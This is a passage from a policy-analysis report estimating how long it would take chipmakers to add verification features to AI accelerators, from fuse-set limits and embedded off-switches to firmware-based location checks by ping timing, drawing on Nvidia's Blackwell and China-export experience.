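If firmware controls the shutdown, engineers can change the firmware to collect the count before cutting the power. The chips already in the lab and the production wafers then work. This fails if the circuits switch themselves off without using firmware. It also fails for the first code that a security processor runs, because manufacturers usually fix that code in the silicon so that nobody can replace it.

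*Metal layers.* A factory builds the transistors first and the metal wiring on top of them. Engineers can keep the transistors and change some of the wiring to connect a few of the spare gates, for example to delay the shutdown signal until the count has arrived. Many chipmakers hold back some wafers before the wiring stage for this purpose. If only the last 20 of 100 layers remain, processing takes 20 to 30 days instead of four months, and new masks, wafer test and packaging bring the total to 2 to 3.5 months. A change lower in the wiring takes longer. If the factory has no held wafers, the chipmaker still saves money on masks but has to wait for a complete run.

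Some faults need new transistors. For instance, if the architects made the memory for the total too small, rerouting cannot enlarge it. The company goes back to layout, repeats sign-off, buys a full set of masks and starts new wafers.

The quickest fix for a verification feature may be the weakest. A firmware workaround makes the meter's count only as trustworthy as the firmware, and the designers may have put the meter in hardware to avoid relying on firmware. A wiring change is also risky if it moves the wire that carries the key.

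### How many versions a chip needs

First-silicon success means that a chip's first version goes into production without a respin. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of participants working on conventional chips reported it, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Before 2024, the share had been around 30 percent for about 20 years, as Siemens wrote of its 2022 survey. The 2024 change in recruitment makes the older figure harder to compare, but both recent surveys used the new method, so it cannot explain the latest drop. The 5 percent represents about 16 of 320 participants, and sampling error alone could put the true share between about 3 and 7 percent.

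Many of the first versions in that 95 percent start up, run software and go to customers as samples, but still need a change before mass production.

A simple model turns the success rate into an expected number of versions. Suppose that each version succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The company always makes the first version. With probability 1 − *p* that version fails, and the company is back where it started. The expected number of versions *E* therefore satisfies

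*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

At the old rate of 30 percent, *E* is 3.3. At 14.4 percent it is about 7, and at 5 percent it is 20, which means 19 respins. If each respin took five months, the average chip would arrive almost eight years after its first tapeout. An older survey shows how far this model is from industry practice. According to SemiWiki, 30 percent of designs in 2016 succeeded on the first tapeout, about 40 percent needed one respin and about 20 percent needed two.

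| Versions needed | 2016 survey | Model with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | About 40% | 21% |
| 3 | About 20% | 15% |
| 4 or more | About 10% | 34% |

Seventy percent of projects failed at the first attempt. Of those, 57 percent (40 percent of all projects) succeeded at the second, and two thirds of the rest succeeded at the third. Counting the remaining projects as four versions each, the average was 2.1 versions per project instead of 3.3.

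The model is wrong because each version's chance of success depends on what came before. In a real project, engineers learn from the first chip where many of the faults are, and most of the circuits in the second version have already worked in silicon. In the 2018 survey, success at the first attempt got worse while success at the second improved, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. Companies also decide when a chip is good enough, and may ship one with known faults if firmware can work around them. But one fault can hide another, so if the meter never starts, engineers can't find out whether it also loses counts.

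Combining the 2026 first-attempt success rate with the 2016 rates for later attempts gives an average of about 2.5 versions. That may be optimistic, since firmware and security problems now contribute more to respins than they used to, and the success rates for later attempts may have fallen too. A reasonable plan for a new accelerator includes at least one respin, preferably of the metal layers only.

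Nvidia should have a better than average rate of first-silicon success. Siemens EDA pointed out that first-silicon success has fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, a group that includes cloud companies. A rule that applied to every accelerator would therefore cover some of the least experienced accelerator designers, and they would probably be the last to comply.

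### The Blackwell mask change

Despite its experience, Nvidia had production problems with its Blackwell GPU in 2024. In May, Huang said that Blackwell would begin shipping in Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July, and ramp up after that, according to Quartz. In early August, there were reports of a delay of three months or more. On August 28, finance chief Colette Kress confirmed that Nvidia had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024).

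Yield is the share of finished chips that work. Blackwell's circuits worked as designed, and customers were already testing functional samples, according to Fierce Sensors. But too few of the chips were good enough to sell. Huang said no functional changes were necessary, and in October he called the problem a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault.

Nvidia did not say how many layers it changed. The new production ramp was due in the fourth fiscal quarter, which began in late October, roughly three months after the first reports of trouble. That would leave little time for a full mask set and four months of wafer processing, so a change to a few layers seems more likely. However, Nvidia may have found the fault and ordered the masks well before the press heard of it.

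The length of the delay depends on which schedule it is measured against. The trade outlet CRN cited a report that the first Blackwell design would arrive in the fourth quarter instead of the third, a slip of about three months. Fortune (2024) noted that Nvidia was still on time by its looser promise to start shipping in the second half of the year, though late in that range. Nvidia shipped samples in the second quarter, and Kress still expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter.

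The fault left Blackwell fully functional, and Nvidia is the most experienced company in the business, but volume shipment still slipped by about a quarter. Nvidia expected to ship more of its older Hopper chips in the meantime. If Blackwell had been the first generation with a meter, customers would have spent that quarter installing accelerators without one.

### An example timeline

The dates below are illustrative. They follow from the durations above if an accelerator with a new meter tapes out on July 1, 2027, roughly when Nvidia's Feynman might.

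| Step | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First packaged chips | November 1, 2027 | December 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Correction designed | Firmware only, during testing | February 1, 2028 | May 1, 2028 |
| Corrected chips in the lab | None needed | May 1, 2028 (metal layers) | November 1, 2028 (full mask set) |
| Testing, qualification and server integration done | April 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 | April 1, 2029 |
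| Volume shipment | April 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 | July 1, 2029 |
| Time since tapeout | 9 months | 13 months | 24 months |

The low case assumes slightly faster handling of the first wafers, then the same five months of lab work as Rubin. In the middle case, engineers take two months to find a fault and design the correction, the factory uses held wafers, and final testing is shorter because much of it was already done on the first version. The high case assumes a fault in the transistors, a complete second run, and a three-month wait for packaging or memory. Based on the survey figures, the low case is unlikely for most companies. Outcomes can also be worse than the high case. Meta once scrapped a chip at about this stage, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Begins Testing its First in-house AI Training Chip*.

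Faster design does little to shorten the times in any of these columns. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a very large inference chip, in June 2026 after nine months of development, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). The companies disclosed few details, and it is unclear where the nine months begin and end. Even if they cover only design, a chip like that still has to go through the same factory and packaging lines as everyone else's.

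The first chips may also ship before their meter works. If the only serious fault is in the meter, a chipmaker with billions of dollars a month at stake has a strong incentive to sell the accelerator with the meter switched off and correct the wiring in later batches. In the example, the accelerator would go on sale in April 2028, and the first ones with a working meter would follow in August. Customers could hardly tell the two versions apart, and chips sold in those four months would never have a working meter unless firmware could compensate for the fault.

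## How the kind of feature changes the schedule

The meter in that example uses ordinary circuits, so its schedule depends mostly on that of the accelerator around it. Some features take much less time because they need only a permanent setting in a finished chip. Others need a second chip in the package, a new kind of memory, or a material never used in accelerators before, which involves more companies and more parts to retest.

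### Settings fixed at final test

Most large chips contain fuses, tiny elements that a test machine can permanently alter. The chip reads them every time it starts and keeps the parts they mark switched off. Manufacturers mainly use fuses to disable defective parts so that they can still sell the die. The full H100 design has 144 clusters of arithmetic units and the server version uses 132, so Nvidia can sell a die with a few bad clusters. Fuses can also turn off parts that work.

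Nvidia's chips for China show how quickly a company can limit the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In late August 2022, Nvidia said that the US government had added its A100 to the export control list, The Express Tribune reported. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came out on October 7. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covered chips that could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, or could be programmed to do so. The A100 ran at exactly 600. According to Wang's *Nvidia Start Selling A800 GPU Chips in China* (2022), the replacement, the A800, ran at 400, did not differ significantly from the A100 in other ways, and was on sale in China by November 8.

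A speed limit in ordinary software would not have been enough, because the rule mentioned programming. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Sell New Chip in China* (2022) quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Fuses are the most likely way Nvidia enforced the limit. The A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and turning off four of them leaves 400 gigabytes per second.

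Nvidia said A800 production began in the third quarter. If it meant the calendar quarter, production started within about five weeks of the August notice, before the October rule existed. If it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, the gap was at most about two months. Either gap is too short for new silicon, which takes about five months just to get from tapeout to the first packaged chips. Nvidia must have altered a chip it was already making, or prepared the change before the notice.

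The second round took longer. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the thresholds. According to a regulatory filing by Nvidia (2026), the new ones covered both the A800 and the H800, a similarly limited version of the H100. Nvidia planned to have samples of three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2, in November and to start production in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. Planning to deliver samples within weeks suggests that Nvidia had variants ready or only needed to change settings.

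The H20 then slipped into early 2024 because server manufacturers had trouble integrating it, according to sources in *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (Potkin and Mo, 2023). Server integration can therefore delay even a chip that needs no new silicon. DT Next reported that the L20 was still on schedule. The difference may be that the H20 goes onto a board with eight GPUs, while the L20 is a card that plugs into a standard slot.

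| US restriction | Nvidia's response | Time from restriction to product |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in late August 2022, rule on October 7 | A800, in production by late October at the latest | At most about 2 months |
| Rule of October 2023 | Samples of two new chips with customers by February 21, 2024 | About 4 months |
| H20 restriction of April 9, 2025 | No further version of the same design | None |

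The February date comes from an interview with Huang in *Nvidia has begun sampling two new AI chips for China market* (Nellis and Mo, 2024). Kress said on that quarter's earnings call that Nvidia had started shipping products that needed no license (Fortune, 2024). Huang added that Nvidia had reconfigured its products so that software could not undo the limits, and that this took some time (*Nvidia sampling alternative AI chips to China*, South China Morning Post).

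The method stopped working in 2025, when the government restricted the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Huang said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." Nvidia could presumably have turned off more of the chip, but probably nobody would have bought the result, since Nvidia later wrote that it could not offer a competitive product that both governments would approve.

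So two to four months is a fair estimate for this kind of change, at least for a company in a hurry. Nvidia was in a hurry because China had brought in as much as a quarter of its data center revenue. But all of these changes removed or limited existing functions. Fuses can limit link speed, close a debugging port or block counter resets if the designers provided a fuse for that purpose, but they cannot add a counter.

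A limit may also work as designed and still fail to achieve its purpose. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which had about half the link bandwidth of H100s, by carefully overlapping computation with communication.

### Logic made from standard circuits

A feature that needs new circuits but no new manufacturing step has to wait for a suitable chip design. A meter can be fairly self-contained, but the off-switch that James Petrie proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is harder to add because its circuits are spread across the chip.

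When the chip powers on, each security block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorizer, such as a regulator. The authorizer signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if the license is valid, raises the allowance. Each operation the block guards uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it guards. Old licenses don't work because the block generates a new number each time. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

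The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, and the other parts are small. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. That is where the figure of half a percent of an H100 comes from:

40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

On a die of 814 square millimeters, half a percent is about 4 square millimeters. The true area could be somewhat larger, since memory cells pack more tightly than logic and the blocks also need wiring, but it would still be a very small part of the chip.

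The design work depends much more on where the blocks go. Each block must control an essential part, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, so the teams that design those parts must all change their circuits. A block in a busy pipeline may delay a signal past the next clock tick. Petrie suggests putting blocks where signals arrive well before the tick, but engineers have to find thousands of these places. Someone must then check that every route for data and computation in the finished layout passes through several blocks. Otherwise a programmer could write software that uses only the unguarded routes.

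Failures are another problem. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking during the chip's life. With 10,000 blocks, about 1 percent of chips would lose at least one. If the chance were one in 100,000, almost 10 percent would. Designers could use fuses to turn off a broken block together with the arithmetic cluster it guards, but the architects would have to plan for that. A fuse that only bypassed the block would be simpler, but it would be an obvious target for attackers.

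The blocks also need a way to exchange numbers and licenses with the outside world. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, which is consistent with a chip that has roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, it would be 160 kilobytes. A network can easily carry either amount, but operators who have disconnected a data center from the internet to protect its models may object to any regular outgoing message.

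Some decisions that seem political also have to be made before tapeout. In the main design, the masks contain the authorizer's public key, so governments must agree on who controls the off-switch before the factory can make the chip. If somebody later steals the matching private key or breaks the signature method, nobody can update the blocks already in service. Ansari mentions the same weakness in confidential computing, where replacing an outdated cryptographic method can require replacing the hardware.

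Petrie's remedy is to mix several block designs, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. This makes the chip harder to attack but gives the verification team several designs to test. In one design, each block stores 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, a type of memory that a high voltage writes permanently. If a chip had 1,000 such blocks, the factory would have to load 10 million secret bits per chip and give the authorizer a copy.

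Petrie also suggests that the blocks could sign records of the computations they allow, which would make the off-switch a verification feature too. But signing needs a private key, and the main design avoids storing any secrets on the chip. Adding signing would therefore give up one of the design's best protections and require the factory to load keys onto the chips.

None of this requires a new manufacturing process, and Petrie points out that chip designers routinely add circuit blocks from outside suppliers. But they more often add a few large blocks than thousands of small ones inside the arithmetic pipelines, and Petrie accepts that the off-switch could complicate layout. If the request came before the architecture freeze, the extra layout and testing might add a few months. After the freeze, the off-switch would have to wait for the next new architecture, as a meter would.

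Only the accelerator's designer can make these changes, and Nvidia is unlikely to make them voluntarily. It warned investors that mandatory tracking and throttling features could introduce vulnerabilities, expose the company to liability and reduce demand.

### A second chip or a different memory

A chiplet is a small, separate die in the same package as the main one. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a guarantee processor on a chiplet so that its designers could work separately from the accelerator team. They estimate that designing the processor as a reusable block would take 10 to 40 person-years, or six months to two years for a team of 20. The designers could publish the whole design, since a guarantee processor needs none of the accelerator's trade secrets.

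The main die still needs a port for the chiplet. If the chiplet only reads a few measurements, a slow port is enough, and the die may already have one. An interlock is much more demanding because all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. On an H100, that would use about 0.5 percent of the chip's low-precision computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3 percent for traffic to other GPUs and 11 percent for memory traffic. Dedicated circuits should be more efficient, but an interlock between the die and its memory would still be a large, fast chip, and any delay it added would affect every memory access.

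Engineers also have to change the package to make room for the chiplet on the connecting layer, add wires, supply power and remove heat. They then have to repeat the reliability tests, because the materials expand by different amounts as they warm up and the added chiplet changes where the package bends. A common test moves samples between hot and cold up to 1,000 times, which takes three to six weeks at one or two cycles an hour. If a joint cracks, engineers have to revise the design and run the test again.

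No good public figures exist for how long it takes to requalify an accelerator package with a security chiplet. Two or three rounds of qualification, with new parts made between rounds, could plausibly take six months to a year. Much of that can overlap with the design of the main die. The chiplet would also make the connecting layer larger, so each wafer would yield fewer packages at the stage where capacity was tightest in 2026.

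Nvidia tends to sell repackaged versions of its chips between new architectures, and a chiplet could be added to one of these. If Feynman's main die happens to have a suitable port, a 2029 version might include a guarantee chiplet. Otherwise, the chiplet couldn't be added until the next architecture, around 2030.

Verification logic could also go in high-bandwidth memory. A processor inside a memory stack could take snapshots of the workload and recompute random samples to check what the accelerator reports. Memory makers want such processors mainly to move less data. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also mentions the logic layer of a memory stack as a well-shielded place for security blocks.

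Putting the feature in high-bandwidth memory would require different partners. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and their stacks go into accelerators from many designers. If all three cooperated, one feature could reach Nvidia, AMD and Google chips. If one refused, buyers could choose its memory instead, unless the accelerator rejected stacks without the feature, which would require a change to the main die.

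The memory makers would have to test that the extra logic doesn't overheat the memory above it, and each accelerator company would have to qualify each supplier's stack again. The design of Feynman's custom memory is probably too far along to add this logic, so the memory for the following architecture is a more realistic target.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but their estimate for hardware built into the accelerator runs from about the end of 2028 to early 2033, counting from April 2025. This helps explain why they recommended starting with a modified network card.

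### Sensors, meshes and new process steps

A protective mesh is a long, folded wire that covers whatever needs protection. A circuit measures the wire's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it holds), and cutting or moving the wire changes the reading. Other sensors detect laser light, radiation, sudden changes in temperature or disturbances in the supply voltage.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) produces a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences. In the usual version, ordinary memory cells settle at power-on into a pattern of ones and zeros that differs slightly on every chip. A PUF can also use the electrical properties of a mesh, so that damage to the mesh destroys the key. The PUF needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. They suggest pairing a PUF with an active sensor.

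Some of these features need only standard circuits. Designers can draw a mesh in the chip's upper metal layers, build a voltage sensor from normal gates and take a PUF key from normal memory. All three can go into the next chip design, although the PUF needs long tests to show that its key doesn't change as the chip ages. The mesh would compete with power wiring for space and would not protect the back of the die, which faces the cooler in a modern accelerator.

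Covering the back is much harder because the heat leaves that way. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts from two dies with a combined area of roughly 16 square centimeters, or 75 watts per square centimeter. The temperature rise across a thin layer is the heat flow per unit of area times the layer's thickness, divided by how well the material conducts heat. For a layer 0.1 millimeters thick that conducts 1 watt per meter per degree, as a heat-conducting plastic might:

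750,000 × 0.0001 ÷ 1 = 75 °C

An accelerator could not tolerate that. The layer would have to be far thinner or conduct heat far better, while still electrically insulating the sensing wire from the metal around it. Materials engineers may well find a material that works, but they would then have to show that it lasts.

How long it takes to add tamper detection depends on how many false alarms the chips' owners will accept. A false alarm might erase an accelerator's keys or disable it permanently, whereas operators can restart a job after an ordinary fault. Owners already tolerate frequent faults of that kind. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

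Suppose the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 accelerators over five years. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the sensor may trip at most once in 43.8 million hours of use. To show this with 90 percent confidence, testers need about 2.3 times as many hours, or 100 million, without a false alarm. With 1,000 samples, the test would last more than 11 years.

Chipmakers shorten such tests by running samples hot. If heat speeds up aging 50 times, 11 years of aging takes about 12 weeks. Engineers know roughly how much faster heat ages familiar circuits, but for a new mesh or adhesive they first have to measure this by running samples at several temperatures until enough of them fail. Testing with heat may also fail to reveal the real problem, which could be vibration during shipping or coolant seeping into a joint.

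A sensor that must work while the accelerator is unplugged also needs a battery, perhaps one that lasts for months in a warehouse. Designers then have to decide whether the chip should erase its keys when the battery runs flat. If it does, an owner who neglects the battery may lose an expensive accelerator. If it doesn't, an attacker can wait until the sensor loses power and then tamper with the chip undetected.

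The response to tampering may also require new manufacturing work. Petrie and Aarne describe scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip that would disable it when triggered. The technology already exists, but using it this way requires deep changes to the main die. They also mention putting nanothermite, a material that burns intensely, on the chip's surface. Packaging plant operators would want a lot of evidence that it is safe before allowing it on the production line.

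Features that need a new step in wafer processing, such as a sensing layer inside the silicon, take the longest to add. The factory has to develop the step, check that it doesn't ruin good chips, and give designers rules for using it before they can finish a layout. One added step would take less time than the five years TSMC gives for a whole new manufacturing technology, and two or three years seems plausible. Ansari cites an estimate that reaching high standards of physical security "could take several years".

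Development and testing of a new sensor have to be largely complete by the host chip's architecture freeze, since the sensor affects the size, cooling and wiring of the package. An architecture due in 2030 would probably freeze in early 2028. If the sensor were requested in December 2026, developers would have a little over a year for this work. If they needed longer, the sensor would miss the 2030 chips and have to wait until about 2032.

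The table applies the same reasoning to each kind of feature. Its entry points are rough estimates for the first products, assuming Nvidia keeps to its current pattern, the request comes in December 2026, and partners are willing.

| Feature | Who must cooperate | What must be requalified | Earliest entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set by fuses | Accelerator designer, test firm, server makers | Server boards and software | Current chips, in 2–4 months |
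| Self-contained meter | Accelerator designer | The parts of the die it connects to | 2028 if existing counters suffice; otherwise 2029–2030 |
| Embedded off-switch | Accelerator designer, authorizer | Timing, layout and yield across the die | About 2030 |
| Guarantee chiplet | Accelerator designer, chiplet maker, packaging firm | Port, connecting layer, cooling, package reliability | 2029 with a suitable port; otherwise about 2030 |
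| Modified high-bandwidth memory | Memory makers, accelerator designers | Each supplier's stack, memory connection, package | About 2030 |
| Mesh or PUF made from standard circuits | Accelerator designer | Power wiring, stability of readings and keys over time | About 2030 |
| Package mesh or battery-backed sensor | Packaging firm, materials suppliers, accelerator designer, server makers | Cooling, package reliability, false alarm rate | 2030 at best, more likely 2032 |
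| New wafer-processing step | Chip factory, accelerator designer | The process, its yield and the finished chip | About 2032 |

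## What firmware updates can add to chips already built

Everything in that table except limits set by fuses needs a chip that will go on sale in 2028 or later. Firmware updates can add features to accelerators that are already running, and published estimates of the time this takes range from three months for a prototype to about a year for deployment. An update could add location checks, licenses that a chip needs to keep working, or signed records of what the chip has run.

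### Releasing an update

To let the H100 reply to location checks, Nvidia would need to add code that receives a number from a server, gets the security processor to sign it, and sends it back. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, guessed in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this would not be much work for Nvidia.

Testing probably takes longer than writing the code. Engineers have to try the update on every version of the board and with every supported driver. They also have to check that the new command doesn't let anyone read the key or get other messages signed. A serious bug could stop thousands of accelerators from starting, and technicians might have to repair them one at a time.

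The times below are rough estimates. They are consistent with *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which allows about six months to develop a robust licensing update and, in the best case, a year to deploy it.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Engineers add the new command and a way to report it | 1–2 months |
| Testing | Engineers run it on every supported board and try to break it | 2–4 months |
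| Approval and signing | Managers approve the file and a protected machine signs it | 1–2 weeks |
| Packaging | Server makers test it together with their other firmware | 1–2 months |
| Installation | Operators update a few machines, then the rest | 1–3 months |
| Locking | Operators make the chips refuse older versions | 2–4 weeks |

The signing key needs careful protection because anyone who stole it could write firmware that every chip would accept. Companies usually keep such keys in special hardware and require several people to approve each signature.

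Server makers combine the signed file with updates for their own parts. In an NVL72 rack, the GPUs, general-purpose processors, network cards and switches all run firmware, and the versions have to work together. Cloud companies then have to move or pause customers' jobs, because a GPU normally restarts to load new firmware.

Locking relies on rollback protection: the chip rejects any firmware below a stored minimum version number, which can only go up. Suppose the minimum is 5, version 7 has a security hole and version 8 repairs it. After installing version 8, the owner can still go back to version 7 until somebody raises the minimum to 8. Operators have a good reason to wait a few weeks before raising it, because afterwards they can't return to version 7 if version 8 crashes.

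Petrie suggests adding the minimum firmware version to the chip's attestation report, which would otherwise show only what the chip is currently running. An inspector could then confirm that the owner has installed the update and blocked a return to older versions.

A careless release can undo a restriction. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming GPUs could mine cryptocurrency. Within a month of the GPU's launch, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

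Outsiders normally need Nvidia's design documents to write the code, as well as its signature on the result. But Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so a company that makes network cards or management controllers could update its own part without the GPU designer's help. That part could not sign with the GPU's key, however.

### How a location check works

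Ping-based location verification depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. A location check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the reply.
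3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The signature shows which chip replied, as long as nobody has copied its key.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by 200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an example with a server in Osaka and a chip in Tokyo. The average round trip between data centers in the two cities takes 9.33 milliseconds:

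9.33 ÷ 2 × 200 = 933 kilometers

Tokyo is about 400 kilometers from Osaka, and light in a straight fiber would cover that distance in 2 milliseconds each way. The signal actually takes almost 4.7 milliseconds each way because cables take detours and routers need time to pass data on. The extra 2.7 milliseconds more than double the upper bound on distance implied by the delay. Each millisecond added to the round trip adds 100 kilometers to that bound.

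In this example, the 933-kilometer bound is just tight enough to rule out China, because the nearest Chinese territory, close to the borders with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometers from Osaka. If the chip were in Shanghai, an average round trip would take 48.5 milliseconds and the bound would be 4,848 kilometers. A circle with that radius contains both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the slow reply would neither rule out China nor prove that the chip was there.

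A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, because radio and laser links can be faster than fiber. The Tokyo chip's bound would then grow to 1,400 kilometers, which just includes Shanghai. In rough trials, IAPS found that chips whose owners report their locations honestly might fail this stricter test more than half the time. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem, because a round trip of 2 milliseconds would give a bound of 200 kilometers at fiber speed and 300 in a vacuum.

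The chip's own delay also adds to the bound, which would grow by 1,000 kilometers if the security processor took 10 milliseconds to sign a reply. To reduce this delay, the chip can sign once, agree on a temporary key with the server, and then use that key to answer a series of pings much faster. The temporary key must stay inside the chip. GPUs generally can't run the whole exchange themselves, so a general-purpose processor in the same machine as the GPU relays the messages. If that processor held the key, the owner could put the processor in a permitted country and the GPU somewhere else.

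A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends pinging the chip about 20 times from each server and using only the fastest result, because congestion can slow a signal but nothing can make it faster than its physical limit. The servers also ping each other to set a curve relating delay to distance in their region. This gives tighter estimates than the speed of light alone, but less certain ones, because about 5 percent of the measurements used to set the curve fall outside it. The plan therefore calls for repeating any test with a suspicious result over hours or days before accusing the owner.

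How precisely a chip must be located depends on where it is. The plan cites research that achieved errors of about 100 kilometers in Europe with 80 servers, and similar results in the United States with 450. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which 167 public measurement servers located an older Nvidia V100 to within 270 kilometers of its declared site and a newer B200 to within 44 kilometers. An error of 270 kilometers would be fine for a chip in Brazil, but for one in Taipei it would not rule out Fuzhou, a Chinese city about 250 kilometers away.

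An owner who slows the replies only makes the circle larger, which looks suspicious. To make a chip look closer than it is, the owner has to get replies back faster than the server expects, take over some of the servers, or copy the chip's key. IAPS concludes that a sophisticated attacker could sometimes do this but would struggle to do it consistently for many chips. Placing more servers near the declared site makes cheating harder.

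### Working versions of location checks

Transformer reported that engineers have demonstrated a basic version of this on H100s without new firmware, using the chips' existing attestation keys, with servers rented from Google. The demonstration showed that the keys and the timing work together, but it was not designed to withstand a serious attack.

The June 2026 test required even less from Nvidia. The V100 has no attestation key that a renter could use, so the software measured tiny differences in delay between parts of the chip and used them as a fingerprint. This is useful for checking a cooperative cloud company, but it is weaker than a secret key, and the owner can refuse to run the software.

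Companies have also built versions for their own use. Google already tracks the locations of the AI chips in its data centers, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software uses the GPU's confidential computing features and, according to The Decoder, measures the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

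Nvidia presented the software as part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. The company would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, though its representatives reportedly told a congressman that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible*, 2026).

Nvidia's version is optional, so a cloud company that wants to reassure a regulator can install it, but a smuggler won't. A foreign government might also distrust results from servers that Nvidia runs. That problem is easier to solve, since several governments could each run servers and send their own random numbers to the same chips.

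### Time, cost and value

IAPS has estimated that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists location verification among the methods that could be ready in about a year. The two estimates are compatible if the first new firmware comes out after six months and server makers, operators and regulators need the rest of the year. The existing prototype and Nvidia's software make six months plausible for a first release, but neither shows how long it would take to harden the update against a hostile owner.

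Cost is a poor explanation for any delay, because the estimates have grown but are still small. In 2024, IAPS expected the system to need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its later estimate was 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald use that range and add less than $1 million for developing the firmware. Nvidia took in $12.5 million about every 35 minutes in 2025, based on The Next Platform's estimate of its revenue from server parts.

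*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the most thorough comparison with other methods. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mailing chips to an inspector and inventory software all failed on security, and some also failed on other criteria.

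The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That is a strong result, but all the scenarios share one model's assumptions. Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations, and CSET recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Inspections and pings each cover a weakness of the other. US prosecutors allege that three men connected to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. A dummy cannot sign a reply to a ping. But pings work only once a chip is installed and connected, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and a chip can easily change hands on the way to its first data center. Regulators would need a list of exported chips and their owners to notice when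 a chip never replied.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location alone reveals little, since an intermediary with ties to China might be using a GPU in Singapore. The first objection seems too strong, given that Google already tracks its own chips. The second is correct, because a location check can help find smuggled chips but can't show who is using a chip over the internet.

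Even a modest system would give US officials more information than they have now. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that it would separate chips that have very likely not been smuggled from those that deserve investigation.

### Offline licensing

A location check only provides information. Offline licensing also gives a regulator some control, because the chip stops or slows down unless its owner regularly obtains a new license. "Offline" means the chip needs no permanent internet connection, since the owner can request a license by email and load it by hand.

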